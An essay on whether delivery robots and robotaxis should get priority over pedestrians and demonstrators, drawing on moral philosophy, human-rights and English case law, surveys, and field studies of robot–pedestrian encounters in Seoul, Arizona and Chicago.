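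To test whether readers share this view, Williams imagines wise, benevolent aliens who conclude, after a fair assessment, that the world would be better without us. He thinks a person might reasonably side with humanity anyway. A super-beneficiary could put us in much the same position. Shulman and Bostrom say that if such beings already existed, a simple utilitarian theory would require us to give them everything and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. Someone could reasonably refuse without finding a mistake in the utilitarian calculation.

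Critics call this speciesism, by analogy with racism. Schwitzgebel describes excluding humanlike AI on grounds of species as "noxious bigotry". Williams answered the comparison by saying that racists have usually felt the need to back up their prejudice with false claims about other people's abilities or character, which suggests that even they don't treat race as a reason by itself. But some racists would have been happy to say only that they preferred their own kind, and they would still have been wrong.

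A less biological version of the defence is that we may favour members of our own community. States already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this wouldn't always favour humans, because people might be closer to an AI that worked alongside them than to strangers on the other side of the world. If the feeling robot had delivered to the same street for years and the demonstrators had arrived from elsewhere that morning, the robot might have the stronger claim to belong to the community.

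Partiality also has limits. A father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child, but he may not push the stranger's child into the road to get his daughter to school on time. Similarly, a preference for humans could justify saving a person before an equally conscious robot, but not kicking the robot because it was in the way. So Williams's argument is most plausible in emergencies, where somebody has to lose, and less plausible in an ordinary delivery.

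When there is enough for everyone, people may not have to choose between human and machine claims. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans the rest. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% would still be a vast amount. Pavement space can't grow like that, but the demonstrators could make a similarly lopsided compromise by continuing their protest and opening a gap for a minute.

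### What people say they would do

Experiments suggest that people's priorities depend heavily on how the robot is described. In an early study, published in 2019, Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues asked adults whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that was obviously a machine, according to LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit*. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports that participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot presented as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions.

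Mamak finds these results alarming. But if participants believed the description, they weren't simply making a mistake, since a robot that really felt pain would have a claim that an ordinary machine lacks. The experiment is more worrying as a sign of what companies could achieve by describing ordinary machines this way. The choices were also imaginary, and people who hesitate over a questionnaire might act differently with somebody bleeding in front of them.

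*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) reports an online experiment in which 1,163 participants judged how wrong it would be to harm various AIs. All 11 of the features it varied made harming the AI seem worse. A humanlike body had one of the largest effects, along with signs of good will such as cooperating and recognising emotions. People may therefore care less about a robot with feelings if it looks like a box on wheels.

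People seem more willing to protect robots than to give them freedoms. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,270 internet users about 11 possible rights for future robots and AI systems. Respondents opposed most of these rights but supported a right against cruel treatment. They became more favourable to robot rights in general after reading about other nonhuman holders of rights, or after the researchers corrected common misconceptions.

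Opinions may also be changing with age and experience. Schwitzgebel cites a 2021 survey in which a large majority of Americans and Canadians under 30 thought robots might someday really feel pleasure and pain, a view much less common among older people. In the 2023 round of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of a representative sample of American adults, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported banning it. Schwitzgebel's advice not to build such machines may therefore be more popular than any of the rights he considers giving them.

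## The right to demonstrate when it blocks traffic and deliveries

Demonstrations delayed lorries, buses and commuters long before there were delivery robots, and courts have had to decide when other people must put up with the disruption. Today's robots have no claims of their own, so when a demonstration blocks one, the dispute is between the demonstrators and the people who want the delivery, and existing law covers such disputes.

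### How courts weigh a demonstration against other interests

Most countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects peaceful assembly in Article 21. *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* explains that article. It comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts who monitor the treaty. The committee's comments are an authoritative guide to the treaty, but they don't bind courts as the treaty does.

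The authorities first have to decide whether an assembly is peaceful. The Committee counts physical force against others as violence if it is likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property. Pushing, shoving and holding up cars or pedestrians don't count. A crowd that leaves no room for a robot is therefore still peaceful. Downes wouldn't be an assembly if he were demonstrating alone, but the Committee gives a single protester comparable protection under the right to free expression.

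The authorities must then justify any restriction they impose. Suppose a police officer wants to order the demonstrators away from the political office because the meal robot can't get past. The order has to meet four conditions:

1. It has a basis in law, and the law is precise enough for people to know how to behave.
2. It serves an aim on the treaty's closed list: national security, public safety, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others.
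3. It is necessary, which means that it answers a pressing social need and that no milder measure would do.
4. Its benefits outweigh the harm it does to the right of assembly.

Lawyers call this the test of *proportionality*, although some use the word only for the final weighing. The officer's order would probably fail this test because he could take milder measures, such as asking the demonstrators to leave a gap or asking the operator to send the robot round the block. Even if neither worked, delaying one dinner delivery is a poor reason to end a political protest.

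The Committee expects businesses and the wider public to accept some disruption, and it wants extra protection for assemblies with a political message. As far as possible, demonstrators should be within sight and sound of the people they are addressing. Moving a protest from the political office to a distant car park would clear the way for deliveries but defeat much of the protest's purpose. Failing to notify the authorities in advance does not by itself justify breaking up an assembly. If a peaceful crowd causes a lot of disruption, for instance by blocking traffic for a long time, the police may as a rule disperse it only when the disruption is "serious and sustained", and a ten-minute delay to a robot does not meet either condition.

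American courts use a somewhat different test for rules about the time, place and manner of a protest. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that such a rule must not depend on the content of the speech, must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and must leave ample other ways to communicate. But the rule need not be the least restrictive one that would work, so the government has more latitude than the Committee would give it. A city could probably require every demonstration to keep a strip of pavement clear, but it would have much more trouble defending a rule that applied only to demonstrations against robot companies.

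### A motorway, three highways and an arms fair

In June 1998 an environmental group blocked the Brenner motorway in Austria, a major trade route between northern Europe and Italy, for almost 30 hours to protest against lorry traffic through the Alps. The group had given four weeks' notice, and the authorities had decided not to ban the protest. Schmidberger, a German haulage firm, sued Austria for 140,000 schillings. It claimed that five of its lorries had been unable to use the road for four days, because the protest fell between a public holiday and a weekend, when Austrian law already kept most heavy lorries off the roads.

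The firm relied on the free movement of goods, a founding principle of the European Community. In *Schmidberger* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Communities agreed that Austria had restricted that freedom by letting the protest go ahead, but found the restriction justified. Neither trade nor assembly was an absolute freedom, so the court weighed the two. The demonstrators had closed one road on one occasion to express an opinion, not to keep out particular goods. The authorities had publicised the closure and arranged other routes. Confining the protest to the roadside or to a few hours could have deprived it of much of its effect. Austria had not broken Community law, so it was not liable to the firm.

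Schmidberger had already lost in the first Austrian court because it hadn't proved that its lorries needed the motorway on those days, or that they couldn't have taken another route once the firm knew about the protest. A robot's operator that knew about a demonstration in advance would have the same difficulty.

Lithuanian farmers fared worse in the European Court of Human Rights' *Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania* (2015). In May 2003 they had permits to demonstrate over falling produce prices at designated places, two of them right beside a highway, and did so for two days without interference. When talks with the government stalled, more than 2,000 of them moved onto three major highways, and some parked tractors on one of the roads. The disruption lasted about 48 hours, until the farmers heard that the talks had succeeded. They let some vehicles through, but long queues of lorries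 formed. Four logistics firms reported losses of about €7,300 in total.

Lithuanian courts convicted five of the farmers under the law against rioting, although the authorities didn't accuse them of violence or damaging property. EFHR's *Case of Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania*, a summary by a human rights group, gives the sentence as 60 days in custody, suspended for a year. During that year they couldn't leave home for more than seven days without permission. Another farmer, who had obstructed traffic by pushing a cart down the middle of the road, received only a fine of about €12.

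A smaller panel of the European Court had ruled in the five farmers' favour by four votes to three. The 17 judges of the Grand Chamber unanimously disagreed. They accepted that any demonstration in a public place may disrupt traffic and that the authorities should show some tolerance. But traffic had flowed normally while the farmers stayed where their permits allowed, so the roadblocks were a deliberate attempt to put pressure on the government by stopping drivers who had no connection with the dispute over prices. The judges held that deliberate disruption beyond what is inevitable doesn't deserve the same protection as the peaceful expression of opinion, and that states have wide discretion to restrict it.

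Rutter and Rayée (2015), writing from a human rights law clinic at Ghent University, argue that applying these principles generally would weaken the protection of assemblies. Their worry is reasonable, because demonstrators often choose a busy place so that people can't ignore them. If a court treated every such choice as deliberate disruption, it would give little protection to demonstrations held anywhere other people are present. The judgment is easier to defend if it applies only to cases like the farmers', in which people had already been able to demonstrate and then closed major roads for days.

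The obstruction in the UK Supreme Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions (Respondent) v Ziegler & others (Appellants)* (2021) was much shorter. In September 2017 opponents of the arms trade lay down on one side of a road leading to an arms fair in London. They had attached their arms to bars inside boxes, and the police took roughly 90 minutes to remove the protesters. Prosecutors charged them with wilfully obstructing a highway without lawful authority or excuse. The trial judge acquitted them, a higher court ordered convictions, and the Supreme Court restored the acquittals by a majority.

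All the Supreme Court judges treated proportionality as relevant to whether the protesters had a lawful excuse. The majority held that even deliberate obstruction can be lawful, depending on its extent and circumstances. The protesters were peaceful, targeted only vehicles going to the fair, left part of the road open, and obstructed traffic for no more than 100 minutes. The two judges in the minority thought the trial judge had weighed these factors badly, but they would have sent the case back for more fact-finding instead of convicting.

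These cases do not establish a time limit that makes a 90-minute protest lawful and a 48-hour one unlawful. The protest on the Brenner lasted almost 30 hours, and the courts were answering different questions. *Schmidberger* concerned whether Austria was allowed to tolerate a protest, while *Kudrevičius* concerned whether Lithuania was allowed to punish one. Both courts gave national authorities considerable discretion, so Lithuania might have been equally free to leave the farmers alone.

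### English law since Ziegler

Later English decisions have limited how far *Ziegler* helps protesters. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Elliott Cuciurean*, Burnett and Holgate (2022) held that criminal courts need not assess proportionality in every case arising from non-violent protest. Cuciurean had occupied a tunnel on land meant for a high-speed railway, and the judges thought a conviction for aggravated trespass was proportionate once the prosecution had proved the elements of the offence. Keleher, a barrister, notes that the Court of Appeal also refused to treat *Ziegler* as a separate ground for halting a prosecution. Parsons, in *Examining protestors rights*, calls the trend a "retreat from Ziegler".

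Protesters charged with obstructing a highway can still plead lawful excuse, so courts can weigh their reasons. But Parliament has made protest riskier. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 allowed courts to imprison people for obstructing a highway, which had previously carried only a fine. The Public Order Act 2023 created an offence of "locking on", aimed at people who attach themselves to things and cause serious disruption, much as the arms-fair protesters did.

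The 2022 Act widened the power of senior police officers to impose conditions on demonstrations that may seriously disrupt the life of the community. One example it gives of such disruption is a significant delay in delivering a "time-sensitive product" to its consumers. A hot meal seems to qualify, because it loses much of its value when it is late. But one late meal would hardly disrupt the life of a community, and any conditions must still be compatible with the right to assemble. The provision would matter more if a demonstration stopped all the robots serving a town centre on a Friday night.

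### Whose interests go on the robot's side

Schmidberger sued over its own losses, relying on the free movement of goods, a principle that protects trade between countries. Nobody in the case thought this principle gave the steel in the firm's lorries a right to cross the Alps. Similarly, the UN Human Rights Committee interprets "the rights and freedoms of others" as those of people who aren't taking part in the assembly. A court would weigh the interests of the people behind the robot and give no extra weight to the robot itself.

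Delaying the meal robot causes small losses to the customer, the operator and perhaps the restaurant, which are easy to compensate. The crowd may also block pedestrians, some of whom have much stronger claims to get through. A wheelchair user who can't reach her home is a far better reason to open a gap than a late dinner. If the demonstrators open one for her, the robot can probably use it too.

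Courts can weigh many small losses together, whereas Scanlon would compare complaints one at a time. The long queues counted against the farmers in Lithuania. If a crowd camped outside a depot for two weeks and kept a hundred robots from leaving, the police would have a better case for intervening, especially if the robots carried prescriptions to housebound people. But the police would have to show that these people depended on the robots. The operator would have a weaker complaint if it could deliver the medicines by van.

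The medical robot raises the issue of public safety. The Committee allows an assembly to be restricted on that ground only when there is a real and significant risk to people's lives or security, or a similar risk of serious damage to property. A patient whose heart has stopped is clearly at such a risk. Asking the demonstrators to open a path for a minute would be necessary and would barely disrupt their protest. If they refused, the police could clear a path using the minimum force needed, but they would still have no reason to send everyone home.

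The feeling robot is the only one of the three with a claim of its own, but it doesn't fit this law easily. The treaty's list of permissible aims is complete and doesn't mention nonhuman suffering. An official might try to treat the robot's distress as a matter of public morals, but the Committee wants that ground used only in exceptional cases. Otherwise, a court would have to read "others" as including robots. If legislators became convinced that delivery robots could suffer, stopping operators from sending them into crowds would be simpler than restricting demonstrations.

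### Standing in the way, blocking robots and burning them

A demonstrator facing the political office may not know that a robot is waiting behind her. Its delay is a side effect of a protest about something else, and the right of assembly would be worth little if side effects of this size were enough to end a demonstration.

She might also block the robot on purpose because it is bringing lunch to the politician inside. Stopping it would be part of her protest, a little like stopping deliveries to an arms fair. Under the reasoning in *Ziegler*, the robot's connection to the politician would help her case, as would leaving the rest of the pavement clear. Her case would be weaker if she stopped every robot in the street to put pressure on a politician who had nothing to do with them.

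Some protesters block robots because they object to the robots themselves. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco calling themselves Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis, which stopped the cars until somebody removed the cones. The group opposed the companies' plans to expand, which state regulators were about to vote on.

Putting a cone on a car does no lasting damage, and these activists had a much closer connection with their target than the Lithuanian farmers had with passing lorry drivers. But protesters who block the very activity they oppose can still be punished. The European Court of Human Rights had earlier accepted penalties for people who obstructed a hunt, the building of a motorway and commercial whaling. An American court would probably treat putting a cone on a car as conduct that an ordinary traffic law could forbid,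 whatever its message.

The effects on third parties also matter. Blocking an empty robotaxi parked at the kerb does little harm to anyone but the company. A robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane may hold up a bus full of people uninvolved in the dispute, and any passenger in the robotaxi may be frightened. Blocking a delivery robot on a wide pavement is usually less serious, if other pedestrians can get round the robot and the person blocking it. Opponents of the machines also have other lawful options, such as a petition like the one Chicago residents have organised.

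Destroying the machines is different from blocking them. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids, people slashed tyres on Waymo cars, smashed windscreens and set several cars on fire. Mathews (2025) reports in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that the passengers had got out beforehand and that no Waymo riders or employees were hurt. The police warned that burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases. Analysts have estimated that each car costs $150,000 to $200,000. It wasn't clear whether people had singled out the cars or the cars just happened to be there.

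Burning a car is serious damage to property, so Article 21 did not protect the people who did it. The Court of Justice drew a similar line in *Schmidberger* when it distinguished the Brenner protest from an earlier case in which protesters in France had destroyed goods from other countries. But the UN Human Rights Committee doesn't let the authorities blame a whole assembly for isolated violence, so someone holding a placard further down the street still had the right to be there.

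Waymo responded by temporarily disabling its cars' ability to drive into downtown Los Angeles while continuing to operate elsewhere in the city, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025). People who wanted a robotaxi downtown could not get one, and arson is not an acceptable way to make a company leave. But the withdrawal shows that an operator can keep its machines away from a demonstration fairly quickly. When police consider whether moving a crowd is necessary, they should ask whether the operator could withdraw its machines instead.

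### Whether obstructing a robot is an offence

An offence can cover people who block robots without mentioning robots. Garden Court North Chambers' *What about the merits?* explains that to prove obstruction of the highway in England, the prosecution must show that someone wilfully obstructed free passage without lawful authority or excuse. A pavement beside a road is part of the highway, so someone who deliberately blocks its whole width might commit the offence whether a robot, a person or nobody is trying to pass.

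The law is less clear if a demonstrator leaves pedestrians free to pass but steps in front of a delivery robot each time it tries to go round her. It remains unsettled whether delivery robots may lawfully use British pavements, so she could argue that the robot had no right of passage to obstruct. A prosecutor might answer that she was obstructing the operator's use of the highway, but would first have to show that this use was lawful.

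A narrower offence in California's Penal Code forbids people to wilfully and maliciously obstruct "the free movement of any person" on a street or pavement. This could apply to somebody who uses a cone to stop a robotaxi with a passenger inside. It is harder to apply to somebody who stops an empty robotaxi or a delivery robot, unless a court treats the company as the person obstructed. That would be a strange reading, because the company itself was not moving along the street.

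Damaging a robot or stealing what it carries can be a crime under ordinary property law. Virginia requires robots to yield, but a state or city could also make it an offence to obstruct one deliberately. Whether Downes would commit an infraction therefore depends on where he is standing, what he does there and perhaps why.

If legislators create such an offence, they should include a defence of reasonable excuse. Under the English cases, that defence would let a court consider that the defendant was taking part in a protest and held up a robot for five minutes. Without it, a court may decide after *Cuciurean* that it cannot weigh those facts.

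### Cameras in the crowd

Delivery robots and driverless cars use cameras to find their way, so one stuck in a demonstration may be filming it, and the police can ask for the recordings. 404 Media reported in April 2025 that the Los Angeles Police Department had obtained footage from a Waymo while investigating a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. Waymo said it releases data only in response to a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order, and narrows or sometimes resists requests that go too far.

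Quintana reports in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"* that Serve Robotics, which makes deliveries for Uber Eats, gave the same police force footage of an attempt to steal one of its robots. The case ended in a conviction. Emails released under a freedom of information request reportedly suggested that the company and the police wanted to work together further. The police replied that robot companies give them footage only when the company is the victim of a crime.

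That limit may not help demonstrators much. If one person in a crowd of 200 kicks a delivery robot, the operator becomes the victim of a crime and has a good reason to give its recordings to the police. These may also show the other 199 people, their placards and the friends they came with. The kick gives the police a legitimate interest in identifying the person who did it, but not in knowing who else opposes the government.

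The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that collecting information can sometimes help the authorities to facilitate an assembly, but says that the collection must not intimidate people or discourage them from taking part. The Committee applies this to private as well as public bodies. People keep a right to privacy when they demonstrate in public, and facial recognition can infringe it by identifying individuals in a crowd. An operator could delete footage it doesn't need, insist on a warrant before handing over the rest, and blur the faces of bystanders in what it hands over. The warrant should cover only the few minutes around the alleged crime.

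Stepping aside for a courier takes demonstrators a moment, but letting a robot drive slowly through the crowd could also give its operator a camera recording of everyone there. That is a good reason to send a robot delivering dinner another way. A robot carrying a defibrillator should still get through, and the demonstrators can dispute the use of the footage afterwards.

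## Who gives way to whom on real pavements

People who meet a delivery robot rarely know which laws apply to it. They step aside or wait, and the encounter ends in a couple of seconds. If people nearly always make way, the robot has priority in practice, whatever rights its operator has.

### Robots that ask people to move

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports on more than 120 hours of fieldwork in Seoul, in a crowded business district and a quieter area of homes and offices. Cheon and Shin followed delivery robots on foot and interviewed the workers who looked after them and the owners and staff of 15 businesses that used them. They also had more than 30 informal conversations with people who regularly shared the pavement with the robots, including couriers, cleaners and residents.

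Pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, while the robots held their course. If someone was in the way, the robot sounded a horn or played a woman's voice saying "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass". The robots made these sounds almost only at people, and went silently round dogs, signs, boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor who was looking at a phone, but quietly went round a barking dog.

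Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people will yield to robots rather than robots to people. The phrase describes how people behave, whereas Hohfeld's "privilege" concerns whether someone has a duty.

One innocent reason for a robot to honk only at people is that a box can't respond. But a robot that can steer round a dog could often steer round a person too. Its maker has chosen to have it honk first, which leaves most of the work of avoiding a collision to the pedestrian.

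Field workers in ordinary clothes also followed the robots with controllers, adjusted their speed and routes, and hid in nearby buildings when customers came to collect their food. So someone who stepped aside for a robot that seemed independent may have been giving way to an employee a few metres behind it.

Cheon and Shin spent one week in each of the two districts, on weekdays during working hours, and don't report the share of encounters in which the person yielded. Their observations can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. Both districts were government-backed showcases for the technology, so people there may have been unusually patient. But the robots had been running for at least 18 months, so novelty probably doesn't explain people's behaviour.

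*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, a paper on the researchers' method, describes their findings as partial and also reports that the robots frequently paused for pedestrians and passing bikes. At lunchtime the robots kept stopping and honking. A robot that stops dead has in one sense given way, but everyone else then has to walk round it.

### Near misses on an Arizona campus

Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) counted encounters in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*. They filmed ten places on the Northern Arizona University campus, where Starship's robots share paths with students, for five days in autumn 2021. They kept 187 hours of video from mealtimes and the breaks between classes.

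For each encounter, they measured the *post-encroachment time*, the gap between one party leaving the spot where their paths crossed and the other reaching it. If a robot reaches the spot two seconds after a student leaves it, the time is two seconds. They called a gap of 1.5 seconds or less a dangerous conflict and a longer gap of up to three seconds a moderate one. Of 201 encounters, 40 were dangerous, 38 with pedestrians and two with cyclists. Another 66 with pedestrians or cyclists were moderate.

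Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young, writing in Policy Options, give the second figure as 60 and say that the robots were mostly to blame. The study doesn't show that they were. It treated whoever reached the conflict area first as having initiated the conflict, and the robot arrived first in 57% of encounters. But a student who walks into a robot that is already there may be entirely at fault.

"Dangerous" is also a strong word for some of these encounters. The thresholds come from research on road traffic, and a robot moving at four miles an hour covers less than nine feet in 1.5 seconds. People on a busy path pass much closer to each other than that. In 12 cases the gap was zero, which could mean a collision or that part of someone's body was above the robot, as when a person steps over it. *Using Unsupervised Learning to Explore Robot-Pedestrian Interactions in Urban Environments* (2024)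 argues more broadly that a measure based only on time and worked out by hand misses much of what happens between robots and pedestrians.

Gehrke and colleagues' results don't show whether robots or people usually gave way. They report that 26% of those who arrived second stopped completely, compared with 10% of those who arrived first, but each group includes both robots and people. They also found that encounters tended to be more severe when a robot cut across someone's path, and that the person often had to take evasive action. The moderate and dangerous conflicts clustered where paths were narrow or crossed and had no markings to show where people should walk.

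The researchers also surveyed people on campus about having to dodge an oncoming robot. Those who often ordered food by robot tended to be more comfortable doing so. Using the service may make people more patient with the robots, or people who dislike the robots may not order from them. Either way, regular customers' comfort is a poor guide to how much inconvenience everybody else should accept.

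### Blocking robots and doing what they ask

Gehrke and colleagues left out encounters that people started on purpose, so their figures exclude pranks and protests. In the quieter Seoul district, some passers-by playfully blocked the robots. Others fiddled with the robots' antennas or opened the food compartments of robots waiting outside restaurants. They evidently didn't think they had to defer to a robot.

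Brščić and co-authors (2015) studied more persistent obstruction in a Japanese shopping mall, where children kept getting in a robot's way and some kicked or punched it. The researchers programmed the robot to predict when this was likely and leave beforehand, which reduced the abuse. The robot gave way to the children, but nobody would infer that they had a right to drive it off. Likewise, the fact that people in Seoul make way for robots doesn't show that the robots have a right of way.

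Researchers have also tested whether people comply with a delivery robot's requests. Cheon and Shin cite an experiment by Washburn and colleagues (2022) and take this kind of work to show that responses depend on the social setting and the robot's behavior. That fits courtesy somewhat better than duty, though people can also be slow to meet an obligation when asked rudely. Operators can use such experiments to find out which request works best, but not whether they are entitled to make it.

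These findings also bear on the proposal by Basu, Omotubora and Fox that robots need to be able to threaten pedestrians with small harms. In Seoul, a horn and a polite sentence seem to have been enough for most people. The robots did struggle in lunchtime crowds, but operators can send fewer of them at that time. Some restaurants there already stopped accepting robot orders when they were busy.

### People who can't step aside

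A pedestrian on foot can easily step aside, but a wheelchair user may have nowhere to go. In Pittsburgh in 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing a busy road in her wheelchair when a delivery robot blocked her way onto the pavement. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street, "blocked by a non-sentient being", as Policy Options quotes her. Birhane and van Dijk use this incident to argue against Estrada. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites interviews in which other people with motor disabilities raised similar concerns and people with visual impairments called service robots "dangerous". A robot can trip a blind person, damage a cane or confuse a guide dog.

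Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 when a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path. He sped up to get round it, but the robot braked and he hit it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* reports that his video of the collision received more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Some viewers accused him of staging it, and he received death threats.

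Serve said it regretted the incident and would improve its robots. According to the company, the system that predicts where pedestrians are going and yields to them had instead made the robot get in Chaney's way. The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop as a safety measure.

If this account is right, the robot was trying to yield, not claiming priority. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step the same way several times until one of them stands still. The robot seems to have done something similar, but the way it stopped caused the crash. A law that requires robots to yield, as Virginia's does, wouldn't have helped much, because the robot was already trying to. A city could instead require operators to show, in tests with wheelchair and scooter users, that their robots leave a clear path.

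Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. That would be useful because people who can step aside may never notice the problem. If most pedestrians quietly make way, the robot completes its deliveries and its operator sees little reason to change anything until the robot meets someone who can't step aside.

### Whether yielding shows that robots have a claim

Even if nearly everyone makes way for robots, it doesn't follow that people owe this to the robots or their operators, since people also walk round things they owe nothing to, such as puddles. A person may step aside for a robot because she is being polite, wants to avoid a bruised shin, or was startled by the horn. None of these reasons requires her to think the robot is entitled to pass.

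H. L. A. Hart distinguished social rules from shared habits. Members of a group may all go to the cinema on Saturday without having a rule that they must. When they do have a rule, they treat it as a standard, so they criticise anyone who departs from it and think the criticism is justified. To find out whether people in Seoul have a rule of giving way to robots, one would have to see how others react when somebody doesn't.

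The little evidence there is suggests that people don't treat giving way to robots as a duty. Cheon and Shin don't mention anyone scolding the people who blocked robots for fun. Office workers on their way to lunch complained that the robot was in their way. People who worked on the street often called the robots *giteukhada*, a Korean word for "admirable" that an older person might use of a child who has run an errand. One delivery driver moved his cart aside at lunchtime because he knew that two robots would be coming. He seems to have done this out of consideration, and probably didn't think of it as a duty.

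The abuse of Chaney does not clearly show that people thought the robot had priority over him. Some commenters declared themselves "team robot", but many of them accused him of crashing on purpose to get money, and people who thought he had every right to the pavement could have made the same accusation.

Courtesy doesn't normally become a duty just because it goes on for a long time. Under English law, a path across a field can become a right of way if the public walks it for long enough, but not if the landowner was giving permission all along. The rule is sensible, because otherwise landowners would have to refuse every favour to protect their rights. Pedestrians would likewise have a reason to stop being polite to robots if being polite lost them their liberty to stand still.

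Reliance provides a better argument for a duty. Driving on the left is only a convention, but once everyone in a country follows it, a driver who ignores it endangers other people. Similarly, if everybody in a crowd expects people to step aside and robots to go straight, someone who suddenly stops in front of a robot could cause an accident. She therefore has some reason to be predictable, but she would owe this to the people around her and the robot's owner, not to the robot. Standing where others can see her would be enough, since even a demonstrator is very predictable after an hour in the same place.

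The robots' side of such a convention is also much easier to change, because a software update can reach a whole fleet, while a person on crutches can't simply move faster. Cheon and Shin suggest designing robots to negotiate, with movements that invite both sides to adjust. Sometimes public pressure changes the robots' behaviour without a redesign. In *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves describe self-driving shuttle buses that kept blocking the road near a school. Parents dropping off their children honked at the buses, and the operators rescheduled them to start after the morning rush.

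### Thomasen on public space

The habit of yielding to robots can also lead to new rules. Pelikan and colleagues report that supermarkets in Finland painted parking areas for delivery robots, and signs then barred bikes from these areas. The change is small, but it reserves space for robots that cyclists could have used.

In *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space*, Canadian law professor Kristen Thomasen worries about larger changes of this kind. She argues that public ownership alone doesn't make a place public. People also have to be able to get into it and use it, which depends on its layout and rules. A park that bans sleeping is less public for someone without a home. Laws about robots can have the same effect, even though they appear to be only about machines.

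She argues that delivery robots get stuck, stop without warning and can't open doors, so they rely on passers-by who gain nothing from the delivery. If this leads to accidents or delays, companies may press for laws that make pavements easier for robots to use. A city might then ban loitering. This would mainly affect people who spend a lot of time on the street because they have nowhere else to go, and it could easily apply to demonstrators too.

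This is a prediction. Thomasen doesn't claim that any city has banned loitering for the sake of delivery robots, but she describes an organisation using a robot against people on the street. An animal charity in San Francisco sent a 400-pound security robot to patrol the pavement near its building, partly to keep homeless people from camping there. After protests, the city ordered the charity to stop using the robot on the pavement or pay $1,000 a day.

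Thomasen proposes two principles. Lawmakers should never put a robot's entry into a public space ahead of people's access to that space and use of it. And where a robot gives people access to a space, the law shouldn't allow this to some people and deny it to others. She illustrates the second principle with the 2016 protests against an oil pipeline at Standing Rock. After a journalist used a drone to film police violence against protesters, the US aviation authority closed the airspace to the public, but the police could still fly drones there. So demonstrators may sometimes need a robot in a public place.

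The first principle works well for the meal robot. If the only way to get dinners through a square is to clear people out of it, the city should do without the robots. Taken literally, though, "never" would also let a crowd delay the medical robot, since the patient down the street isn't trying to use the pavement. Thomasen could reply that the crowd would be making way for the patient, but then applying her principle requires weighing all the human interests at stake, not only people's access to the space.

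She also rejects the argument that robots must be free to use public space because it is public. She seems right, since a person's freedom to walk down a street doesn't extend to a company's machines.

### Chicago and the companies' case

Chicago is now having this argument about delivery robots. Its council approved a trial in 2022, and about 100 robots now work there for two companies, Coco and Serve. In March 2026, one robot from each company crashed into a glass bus shelter within two days. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve said three sensors had failed at once. Coco said its robot's sensors had trouble detecting the glass in dull light, and that a remote operator had decided to steer through the shelter.

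Josh Robertson, who lives on the city's North Side, started a petition to pause the trial until there has been a public hearing. He told the BBC that the robots had seemed impressive until he had to get out of the way of one while walking with his family. Asia Business Daily's *Stop Immediately* (2026) reports that about 4,400 people had signed by June 2026 and that two downtown districts had banned the robots. The trial ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it.

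The companies say their robots are good for cities. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, argues that each robot delivery saves a car journey and so makes the streets safer. Starship says its robots reduce traffic and emissions. Coco says its robots have covered more than a million miles and had never before had an accident like the one at the bus shelter.

A small machine at walking pace is surely less dangerous than a car, so the argument about car journeys has some force. Its strength depends on what the robot replaces. The robot takes a car off the road if a courier would otherwise have driven, but not if the courier would have cycled or the customer ordered only because robot delivery was cheap. Even where traffic falls, drivers and residents get much of the benefit, while pedestrians give up pavement space.

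Robots could also help disabled customers, such as those who can't easily carry shopping home, which would be a serious reason to allow them. But the robots in Seoul couldn't use lifts without human help, and in the quieter district they brought food only to ground-floor collection points. Someone who can't leave her flat would do better with a courier who comes upstairs.

No particular pedestrian is obliged to move just because the robots reduce traffic and improve service for disabled customers, and a city can usually get most of these benefits without asking people to yield. San Francisco, for example, allows the robots only in less crowded areas, where they are more likely to have room to go round people.
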